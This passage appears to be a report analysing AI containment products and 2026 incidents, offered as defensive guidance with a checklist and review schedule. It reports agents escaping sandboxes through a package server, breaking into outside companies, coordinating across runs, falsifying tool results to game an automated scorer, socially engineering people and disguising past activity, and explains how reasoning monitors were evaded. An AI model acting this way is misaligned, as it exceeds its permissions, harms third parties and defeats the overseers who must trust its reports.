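Limits built into chips are a weaker defence against someone who steals a finished model. Barnett points out that a model trained on 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs can run on a cluster of only a few. Encrypting the weights so that only approved chips can decrypt them would help more than a cap, and flexHEGs could support this. A thief who obtained an unencrypted copy could still run it on ordinary chips.

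These limits do very little to stop an agent from misusing access it already has. The coding agent could send the secret key to a stranger using a few hundred tokens, on a properly licensed chip in an approved country. Petrie and colleagues also acknowledge that a flexHEG can't distinguish a search for software flaws meant to fix them from one meant to exploit them, since the computation is the same. The software firm doesn't need to wait for better chips, because a token budget for each job and a way to stop the agent by hand cover most of what compute limits can offer it, as long as someone is available to stop the agent.

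## How layers fail together, and the July 2026 OpenAI incident

By now the software firm may have a sandbox, a firewall, a monitor, a token budget and a gateway that holds the firm's secret key. None of these is reliable enough alone, so the firm will hope that when one fails, another holds, but that works only if the layers fail for different reasons.

### Why adding layers may not help

Suppose three layers each fail in 10% of attacks. If the failures are independent, all three fail in 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 of attacks, or 0.1%. Now suppose that a shared weakness, such as one administrator account that controls all three, also defeats them together in 2% of attacks. The chance of a complete failure is then

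0.02 + 0.98 × 0.1³ ≈ 0.021,

or about 2.1%, which is 21 times as high.

Nearly all of that risk comes from the shared weakness, so the usual improvements hardly reduce it. Adding a fourth layer with the same weakness lowers the risk from 2.10% to 2.01%, and so does halving the rate at which each layer fails by itself. Halving the shared weakness lowers the risk to 1.1%. Before buying another layer, the firm should find out what its existing layers have in common.

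Testing the layers one at a time won't reveal the shared weakness, because each layer looks about equally reliable with or without it. The firm has to attack all the layers at once. In 150 such attacks, it would have a 96% chance of seeing at least one complete failure if the true rate were 2.1%, but only a 14% chance if it were 0.1%.

Layers can also fail in sequence, when breaking one helps the attacker break the next. For example, an agent that takes over the package server might find a password there that gives access to the monitor's settings.

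### How OpenAI's layers failed

In July 2026, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether models can turn software flaws into working attacks. It was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research model trained to be very persistent. OpenAI had switched off the classifiers that block hacking to measure what the models could do. The agents ran in containers with no direct internet access, but they could reach an internal package server much like the software firm's.

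According to OpenAI's technical report, the trouble started during training in May, when agents that couldn't complete their tasks offline began leaving notes for one another on the package server, which was meant only to supply software. By 26 May, some had used a flaw in the server to get online. On 26 June, agents in an ExploitGym run gained administrator access to the server.

The next day, a security tool alerted staff that something was scanning the research network. The responders traced the activity to ExploitGym and saw that agents were using the package server as a message board and a route to other machines. The on-call staff still advised that the run didn't need to be stopped.

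The agents kept working until they overloaded the server late on 4 July. This time the responders found the administrator-level break-in. They took the server offline, rebuilt it, removed the credential that many runs had shared, and blocked the flaws they knew about. But the leaders responsible for incident response still didn't know about the message board or realise how much the agents' communication mattered. Hacking tests resumed on 7 July.

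The repair fixed particular flaws, but the agents still depended on the same product. Early on 8 July, less than two days after the rebuilt server came online, agents reached the internet again. Between 26 June and 13 July, they found at least four previously unknown flaws in the server's software.

On 9 July, an agent that had taken control of the VM around its container tried to connect to the internet. OpenAI's outbound network controls blocked the connection. The agent then reached the internet through the package server.

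Between 11 and 13 July, agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, starting with credentials that its users had accidentally exposed online. They ran their own code on 41 of the company's production workers, which process datasets, and downloaded four private code repositories. They went from access to one worker to administrator-level access across several groups of machines in less than 13 hours.

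Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI contacted the company the next day as a worried customer. On 19 July, six days after the intrusion ended, OpenAI received an alert about separate activity inside its own network. Staff began stopping the tests about five and a half hours later, and on 20 July they linked the Hugging Face attack to OpenAI's own agents.

| Layer | What happened |
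|---|---|
| Container and the VM around it | Two agents separately took control of the VM on 9 July |
| Outbound network controls | Refused a direct connection, but agents went through the package server |
| Package server | Agents found at least four unknown flaws |
| Credentials | Many runs shared one, which agents used to gain administrator access |
| Security alarms | Went off on 27 June, 5 July and 19 July |
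| On-call staff | Let the run continue on 27 June |
| Misuse classifiers and reasoning monitors | Not running on these tests |

The package server was the main shared weakness. It supplied software, connected an isolated network to the outside, and linked separate runs, so its flaws broke several kinds of isolation at once.

On 19 July, agents read 956 secrets from a single store, including credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised the alarm less than three hours earlier. The store was another shared weakness, because anyone who could open it might have been able to attack both the systems and the tool monitoring them.

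### What the agents did together

In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), Wijk and Cotra of the evaluation group METR and Greenblatt of Redwood Research studied how the agents behaved, mainly between 7 and 13 July. They found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

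Most of the agents that joined were trying to find out how the test's automated scorer worked, so that they could pass tasks they couldn't solve. OpenAI says that 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks have never been solved by any model. Those tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

The agents' attempts were therefore far from independent. One agent's discovery quickly became available to hundreds of others, whereas isolated agents would each have had to find their own way out. Some agents deliberately risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group. The lifetime calculation for sandboxes counts an agent's hours as separate chances to escape, so it could greatly overestimate how long a sandbox will last when agents can pool what they learn. Preventing runs from sharing information deserves as much attention as blocking internet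 access.

Wijk and colleagues also found that the agents made little effort to hide from people and often wrote openly that the attack was outside their task. About 7% of the transcripts contained tool results that an agent had falsified, but the falsifications the investigators found were small experiments meant to help fool the automated scorer. Only three to six agents considered alerting a human, and none did. Ethical doubts rarely changed what the agents did. In one exception, an agent asked the others whether it should email a real researcher for access to a dataset, and dropped the idea after another agent vetoed it as social engineering (manipulating people).

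These findings also share a dependency on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack. The investigators had only six days at OpenAI and far too many transcripts to read themselves, so they gave most of the reading to the model. They didn't catch it lying, but they say they might not have noticed if it had lied.

### Whether a reasoning monitor would have stopped it

OpenAI has since extended its monitoring of written reasoning to tests like these. It says the system it now uses would have caught the early activity and alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. It also ran preliminary tests of the review mode it offers customers, in which a second model checks risky actions before they are carried out. That model would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run it examined.

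Agents got past the container, the package server and the credential system, all of which were fixed controls. The controls that might have helped were learned ones, which is some evidence against the common view that fixed controls are more durable.

But the two kinds were tested differently. The agents were looking for a way through the fixed controls. OpenAI tested the learned ones afterwards, on behaviour it had already studied, and it gives no false-alarm rate. The agents also weren't trying to hide from a monitor of their reasoning, which made them unusually easy to catch. The same monitor might detect less of a similar attack by GPT-6 Astra, whose reasoning is often shorter and less revealing.

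An earlier alert would have helped only if someone had acted on it. An ordinary security tool had already alerted OpenAI on 27 June, two weeks before the intrusion. Stopping the run that triggered that alert might not have prevented the July attack, which came from later runs, but a fuller investigation could have exposed the message board. OpenAI now expects staff to pause an activity unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false, a change that may matter as much as the new monitor.

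The incident is good evidence that a set of fixed controls can fail badly against a current model. It is much weaker evidence of how quickly such controls lose effectiveness as models improve, because nobody tested a series of models against the same controls. Some of the controls were also weaker than they needed to be. On 19 July, for example, agents took over a host machine using a Linux flaw that was already public.

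### One evaluator and four developers

OpenAI's agents had to break through a barrier to get online, but in several other cases that became public soon afterwards, the models already had internet access. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes hacking exercises built by Irregular, which also tested GPT-6 Astra. Claude was told in its instructions that it had no internet access, but it did, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular that neither company noticed. Claude models broke into the real systems of three organisations. The two that Anthropic reached hadn't detected the activity.

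Anthropic found these cases by searching 141,006 old runs after OpenAI's disclosure. The search missed a fourth case, from January. Anthropic (2026) reports that it found this case in August, then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

Other developers had the same problem with the same evaluator, Irregular. Meta confirmed to Fortune (2026) that one of its models exploited a security flaw after Irregular accidentally gave it internet access. According to Willison (2026), Google confirmed that Gemini entered three companies' systems during an Irregular test in May, and said the model stopped each time it identified the company as real. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) also lists OpenAI among the affected developers and quotes Irregular's statement that this was not a "sandbox escape or a sophisticated cyber action".

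That description is fair but not very reassuring, because the four developers are competitors with separate security teams, yet all of them depended on one supplier's settings. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* likewise treats Anthropic's cases as one supply-chain problem instead of four independent failures.

Within each exercise, the false belief that the network was closed weakened several layers. Because of it, staff left the network open. They also told the model it was closed, which encouraged it to treat real companies as part of the exercise. The belief probably made close monitoring seem unnecessary as well. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the company had relied largely on a single layer, the configuration of the environment. It monitored some high-risk tests live, but for most it only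 ran automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards.

In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software library, and fifteen real systems installed it within about an hour. The model then used credentials leaked from one of them to get into a security company's database. It kept writing that the internet it could see was simulated. Anthropic first took these statements at face value, then decided that the model had been interpreting the evidence in whatever way let it continue. When Anthropic reran parts of the episode with clearer signs that the systems were real, the model mentioned possible harm more often but mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unmistakable.

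This case also weakens OpenAI's claim about reasoning monitors. Anthropic tested its new monitors on the old transcripts. Those that read a model's reasoning after the event caught the other cases tested but would have missed the Mythos 5 attack, because the reasoning made it seem that nothing real was at stake. Anthropic's live monitors, which can block an action before it happens, caught the behaviour reliably. A monitor that relies on the agent's account of its situation can therefore fail for the same reason as the agent's own judgement, and shouldn't count as an independent layer.

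### AISI's test with the internet switched on

In AISI's July incident, AISI had deliberately given agents internet access so that they could download tools. It had also switched off the developers' hacking classifiers, and it had no monitor built to follow the test as it ran. Only two of the seven models tested took unauthorised actions. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

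The activity began on 25 July, four days after OpenAI's disclosure. On 28 July, AISI's general security monitoring flagged data leaving through Tor, a network that disguises where traffic comes from. Staff stopped every run and isolated the machines within an hour, but by then the agent had been active for up to three days.

AISI had judged open internet access to be an acceptable risk with earlier models, and it says it didn't revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved. The agents' VM sandbox was never breached, but only because no agent tried to break out of it. They had little reason to try, since they already had internet access.

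As in the OpenAI incident, runs that should have been separate influenced one another. One agent left public messages on GitHub offering to collaborate, along with instructions for reusing the accounts it had created. Later agents found and used them.

| Case | How agents got online | Mistaken assumption | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Through flaws in the package server | Blocking the known flaws was enough | Hugging Face's disclosure and an alarm about other activity |
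| Irregular's exercises for Anthropic | Through a connection left open by accident | The exercise had no internet access | A search of old transcripts |
| AISI | With permission | Agents would use the access only to get tools | An alarm about outgoing data |

In these cases, agents also often couldn't finish the job in the intended way. Many of OpenAI's tasks were probably impossible. Some of Anthropic's agents couldn't reach the fictional company they were supposed to attack. Several of AISI's prompts wrongly led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed, though AISI also saw bad behaviour in runs with correct instructions. The software firm could accidentally create similar pressure, for instance by asking its agent to fix a build that needs a package the agent isn't allowed to download.

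### Settings and staff

All seven categories of containment product depend on people to choose the settings and respond when something goes wrong. The mistakes in the table are ordinary, and none requires a flaw in the product.

| Category | What people decide | A mistake that defeats it |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted-model classifier | The score that blocks a change | Raising it to reduce false alarms |
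| Behavioural monitor | Which alarms deserve action | Dismissing a real one |
| Software sandbox | Which folders and devices to share | Sharing the folder that holds the secret key |
| Network isolation | Which destinations to allow | Forgetting that an allowed server can reach the internet |
| Hardware attestation | Which software versions to accept | Still accepting a version with a known flaw |
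| Cryptographic access controls | Who or what gets permission | Giving every run the same powerful credential |
| Limits on computing power | The size of the budget | Raising it for one job and never lowering it |

People probably don't make more of these mistakes just because models improve, but a better model is more likely to notice and use them, as with excess permissions. As an invented example, if the firm always has one wrong setting somewhere, last year's agent might have found and used it in 5% of jobs, while this year's would do so in 50%. The failure rate would then rise tenfold even though the staff were as careful as before. A product with no flaws in its code can therefore still lose effectiveness.

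Staff can also undo the benefit of a product's correct warning, as OpenAI's on-call responders did on 27 June. Similarly, Anthropic's automated checks flagged some training tasks as faulty, but human reviewers dismissed the flags as false positives, and the tasks stayed in use longer than they should have. A second monitor wouldn't have helped much in either case if its alarms had gone to the same people, working under the same assumptions.

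A capable model may also try to deceive those people. The agent that used invented identities to pressure a GitHub maintainer in AISI's test also sent files to real people so that they or their coding tools would run them. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered starting again under a new identity. AISI's last defence was that two people who didn't work for it happened to be careful. The maintainer rejected the code, and a member of the public became suspicious and opened it in an isolated environment.

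That attempt failed, and AISI says it had never before seen an agent aim social engineering at real people. No series of tests yet shows whether successive models get better at deceiving the staff who supervise them, so nobody can say how fast this dependency weakens. The software firm's staff are also in a harder position than the maintainer, who was judging a stranger. They work with their agent every day and expect its requests to be reasonable. If it tells them that a blocked connection is holding up an urgent fix, they may well unblock it.

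### A checklist for finding shared dependencies

The software firm can go through these steps with its own list of products, and ask its suppliers to do the same.

1. For each layer, write down the machine it runs on, the accounts that can change it, where its keys are, who supplies it and who answers its alarms. Anything that appears under two layers is a shared dependency.
2. Assume that the agent controls the package server, and work out which layers would still hold. Repeat this for every other service that the agent can reach.
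3. Check whether any single account or key store could give someone control of both a system and the monitor that watches it. If so, separate them.
4. Look for places where two runs of the agent could leave something for each other, including caches, code repositories and public websites. Give each run its own credential.
5. Before each job, try to reach the internet from inside the sandbox. A contract or a settings page shows only what somebody intended. If an outside company runs the environment, agree in writing who does this check.
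6. Make sure the agent can finish its task within the rules, and give it a way to stop and report if it can't. Anthropic recommends stating limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") and not as facts about the environment, which may turn out to be false.
7. Find out whether the monitor would still raise an alarm if it believed everything in the agent's reasoning. If it wouldn't, add one that judges the actions without reading the agent's explanation.
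8. Stage a realistic alarm at night and time how long it takes for the agent to stop. Decide beforehand that it stops whenever the person on call is unsure.
9. Require a second person, who hasn't been dealing with the agent, to approve any request for wider access that originated with it.
10. After every repair, ask whether it removed the shared dependency or only the latest flaw in it. Then have the strongest available model attack all the layers together, under close supervision and inside a second sandbox with no internet access.

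## Deciding what to buy or fund, and when to review it

The software firm's test results apply only to the agent, products and permissions it tested. The firm therefore needs a deadline for retesting and a list of events that would bring that deadline forward.

### Setting the date

A review should leave enough time to replace a product that fails it. If a product's failure rate doubles every D months, the firm should review it within

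D × log₂(highest tolerable rate / present rate) − months needed to replace it.

Suppose the sandbox fails in 0.1% of test attacks, the firm will tolerate up to 0.4%, and the failure rate doubles every three months. The sandbox will reach the limit in six months. If choosing and installing a replacement takes two months, the review has to happen within four months. If models start improving twice as fast, the sandbox will reach the limit in three months and the review has to happen within one month, because replacing it still takes two months.

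Such a speed-up may already be under way. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as they used to. Anthropic withheld most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the estimate. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish as saying that many of METR's conclusions match his own. Skill at escaping sandboxes may be growing faster or slower, so the firm should estimate D from its own test results where it can.

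Anthropic's safety policy calls for a full risk report every three to six months, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Six months is also a sensible maximum between reviews for the software firm, even for a product whose failure rate looks flat.

The firm needs fixed review dates because it can't respond to a change that nobody notices. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) reports that one of the company's classifier protections had a gap for eleven months. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) confirms that the company didn't find its model's January break-in until August. Reading a vendor's reports might not have revealed either problem, so each review should include a harmless test violation that the product ought to catch.

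### One schedule for three products

Suppose the firm installs the sandbox from the example above in early January, along with a monitor that catches 92% of planted violations and an attestation service that controls which machines may hold the gateway's key.

| Event | Monitor | Sandbox | Attestation service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduled review | Early April: plant the same violations and compare the catch rate | Early May: repeat the attack test with the strongest model available | Early July: check the list of accepted chips and firmware |
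| Stronger agent model | Retest before switching | Retest before switching | Confirm that the agent and gateway run on separate machines |
| Published break | Try the method on the firm's own monitor | Pause the agent until the firm has installed a fix | Refuse the affected chips and replace any key they held |
| Wider access for the agent | Plant violations in the new systems | Lower the tolerable failure rate and recalculate the date | Decide which machines may hold the new keys |

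The monitor has the earliest review date because it is easy to test and tends to get worse gradually, so regular tests can show the decline. Attestation tends to fail suddenly when someone publishes an attack. The firm can't predict when that will happen, so someone there has to follow the chipmakers' security notices.

In February, the agent's developer releases a stronger model. The monitor catches only 83% of that model's planted violations, below the firm's limit of 85%. Until the vendor improves the monitor, the firm uses the new model only for jobs that don't need the gateway. The fix may be quick. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Mitigations* (2025) notes that probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal calculations, generally need retraining for each new model version, but that this often doesn't take long.

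In March, researchers publish an attack on the gateway's chip. The key store rejects the chip, so the agent loses access to the cloud account. The firm moves the gateway to another machine and issues a new secret key, in case someone has already copied the old one. The review dates for the monitor and sandbox don't change.

In April, a manager asks the firm to let the agent read customer records. With that access, a leak would do more damage, so the firm lowers the sandbox's tolerable failure rate from 0.4% to 0.2%. At one doubling every three months, the sandbox's failure rate has already reached 0.2%. The sandbox is due for replacement even though it hasn't changed, and the firm should refuse the request until it has stronger containment.

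Access should end automatically if a review date passes without a review. If nobody has retested the sandbox by early May, the agent should lose its connection to the package server and gateway until somebody does. Otherwise a busy team will probably keep postponing the test.

### Evidence to demand from a seller

Cotra (2026) complains in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that AI companies don't make structured, standardised safety claims that others can cleanly verify or falsify. A buyer of containment products has more leverage than the public and can refuse to pay unless the vendor makes such a claim.

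The vendor should give results for several generations of models, for both an unchanged version of the product and the updated one. A vendor that updates its product for every model can show a steady catch rate even if each version quickly becomes useless. Results for the unchanged version show how fast the product declines, and the difference between the two sets of results shows how much the buyer depends on continued updates. Buyers can also require the vendor to check automated graders against human experts, state the statistical uncertainty and document the test settings, all of which Anthropic advises, as Ryan reports in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*.

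A seller's claim of "no known bypass" means little unless the seller also describes the strongest attacker that tried, including which model it was, what budget it had, and what it knew about the product. *Frontier Mitigations* reports that many developers give testers at least as much access as they expect real attackers to have. A skilled person can also stand in for a future model. A METR researcher got past Anthropic's monitors with modest effort, although METR thought current models would find this very hard (METR, 2026).

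The seller should measure time to repair from the first report of a flaw until customers have the fix, and give the slowest case as well as the median. The buyer should also ask who confirmed that the fix works. When outside testers found flaws in OpenAI's monitoring system, OpenAI said it had patched those affecting its production safeguards, but the testers hadn't verified this, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

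Finally, the buyer should find out what happens when the product stops working. If the monitor's server crashes, the agent might pause or carry on unwatched. Many vendors will be tempted to let it carry on, because customers notice interruptions more than missing protection. A buyer can test this in a few minutes by switching the monitor off.

### Why an argument from inability expires

The software firm might argue that its agent is safe because the gateway refuses every request to delete files, or because the agent isn't skilled enough to escape the sandbox. The argument about skill stops applying when the firm installs a stronger model.

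Even the best-resourced developers rely on arguments like this. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models as low. In October, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was also that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They thought the report's evidence fell far short of confidently ruling out misalignment, and they weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was fairly light and used only Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it made no redactions.

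METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) had already given weight to the limited capabilities of Claude Opus 4. In May 2026, METR (2026) agreed that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research. It considered Anthropic's evidence inadequate, but relied on other evidence indicating that the model couldn't do such research in key fields.

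That inability didn't last long after Opus 4.6 came out in February. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the models Anthropic had by 15 July had crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research, though METR still judged the risk from them to be low.

When an argument expires, its conclusion may still be true, but it needs new evidence. Anthropic released a stronger model, Claude Mythos 5.2, in November and again rated misalignment risk as low. thezvi tentatively agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. METR's October review can't support that rating because it assessed a report on the models that existed in mid-July.

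It is also getting harder to show that a model is unable to do something. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are becoming harder to measure.

The software firm can go through its safety assessment and mark every sentence that depends on something the agent can't do. It should write the name of the model it tested beside each one. When it changes models, it should cross out those sentences and see whether the rest still justifies the agent's access.

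### Whether containment matters only until AI surpasses people

Some people value containment mainly for the extra time it provides. Christiano (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, argues that developers should probably slow down now, until they have the security, governance and risk management to stop when stopping matters more. Containment products could help during that period by catching failures while people can still correct them. OpenAI and Anthropic strengthened their monitoring after this year's break-ins. But the extra time is valuable only if somebody uses it to prepare for stronger models.

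Others expect fixed controls to remain useful for longer, because these controls don't depend on understanding or outwitting the model. *Frontier Mitigations* argues more modestly that a sandbox can limit the harm a model does even if other safeguards fail. The argument is strong for a cable that physically can't carry more than a megabit per second, but much weaker for software such as OpenAI's package server.

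The most pessimistic view is that nothing will contain a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people at almost everything. Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026), in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describe this year's escapes as steps toward the disaster in their title. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* is sceptical of such forecasts, arguing that new risks usually resemble old ones more than people acknowledge, and that the necessary measures are less sweeping or novel than either side thinks. If so, containment products are ordinary security tools that will stay useful as long as people maintain them.

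Estimates of how much time is left differ widely. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, who now expects an "intelligence explosion", a rapid burst of AI self-improvement, in 2027. It also reports that most people in the AI safety community expect the most extreme risks to be a few years away, and that many premises of their arguments are hotly contested. A firm can buy a one-year sandbox subscription without settling the question of timing, which matters far more to someone funding a product that will take years to build.

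### Testing the claim that nothing can contain a superintelligence

*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) offers a mathematical argument for the most pessimistic view. It starts from the halting problem, Alan Turing's 1936 proof that no procedure can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop.

No checker can always tell whether a program would harm people. Alfonseca and colleagues prove this by constructing a program that runs some other program to the end and then harms people. It does harm only if the other program stops, so a perfect checker would solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

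The proof is sound, but getting from there to "superintelligence cannot be contained" takes several further premises.

Under the theorem's definition, a machine is containable only if some strategy blocks its harmful actions and allows all the others. Buyers don't need a product that allows every harmless action. The theorem doesn't rule out a checker that blocks everything it can't prove safe. Such a checker would stop some harmless work but let nothing harmful through.

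The checker must also work on every possible program. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge objects to this requirement in its *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021). Engineers need to know about particular programs, and they have proved important properties of some, including an operating system. Similarly, Pythagoras' theorem has a proof even though no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement.

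Alfonseca and colleagues also assume that a superintelligence can run any program. CSER replies that engineers could build one that can't. That doesn't help the software firm much, because its agent's job is to write and run new programs. A time limit is more useful. Although no method can tell for every program whether it will ever stop, the firm can find out whether a program stops within an hour by running it for that long.

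The proof assumes that isolation works, meaning that a program running in isolation can't hurt anyone. It also assumes that the superintelligence has at least one action available that can. The proof rules out a general test for deciding which programs are safe to connect to the world. It doesn't rule out a fixed limit on what any program can send, such as a one-megabit cable, whose maximum data rate is the same however capable the program is.

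Alfonseca and colleagues accept that an approximate checker could work with a small error rate. They are less hopeful about restricting the machine, because a superintelligence simple enough to verify couldn't help with problems such as epidemics or climate change. This objection is better than their theorem, because fixed limits also make a machine less useful.

### The people who receive the answers

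If a contained AI is allowed to send anything out, safety depends partly on whoever receives it. Alfonseca and colleagues cite the philosopher Nick Bostrom's argument that even a minimal channel can't guarantee safety. They also cite a 2002 experiment by Yudkowsky as a sign that an AI limited to answering questions could still manipulate the people asking them. A person played the AI in that experiment, so it is weak evidence of how trained staff would respond to a real AI.

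One proposed remedy, allowing only yes-or-no answers, limits how much the machine can leak but not what people do because they believe the answers. Twenty answers carry just 20 bits, far too few to reveal a 256-bit key. But if the software firm asks an isolated superintelligence, "Is this change safe to release?" and it answers yes, staff may install thousands of lines of code on connected machines.

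Nobody has proved that a superintelligence would escape a sufficiently strict fixed limit. But stricter limits make the machine less useful, and a limit protects people less the more they act on answers they can't check. The pessimists therefore have a stronger case about a superintelligence that people rely on than about one they keep isolated.

### Choosing a category to build or fund

A new company should prefer a product that it can release within months and keep updating. A monitor or sandbox that loses effectiveness quickly can still be a reasonable choice if its price covers retesting and repairs for every new model. A product that reads a model's internal calculations is riskier for an independent company, because developers of closed models control access to those calculations. Products that narrow an agent's permissions, keep logs it can't alter or stop it reliably are safer choices.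 These products help against today's agents and ordinary thieves, so customers have a reason to buy them whichever forecast is right.

Funders can pay for evidence that vendors have little reason to produce, especially tests of successive models against the same unchanged products. These tests could replace much of the guesswork about which products stay effective. Testing four models against three products, with 100 runs of each combination, would take 1,200 runs. At $168 a run, GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost on AISI's Zero Energy network, the runs would cost about $200,000, plus staff and equipment.

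Slow projects are harder to decide on. Suppose a monitor takes six months to build and a limit built into chips takes three years, and both stop working once AI surpasses people. If that happens in two years, the monitor is useful for 18 months and the chip limit is finished too late to be used. If it happens in eight years, the monitor is useful for seven and a half years and the chip limit for five. If the two outcomes are equally likely, the expected use is 4.5 years for the monitor and 2.5 for the chip limit. At equal cost, the chip limit would have to do more than 1.8 times as much good per year to be the better choice. This comparison assumes that someone keeps the monitor up to date. If the chip limit would keep working after AI surpasses people and the monitor wouldn't, the chip limit could be worth funding even at a much higher cost.
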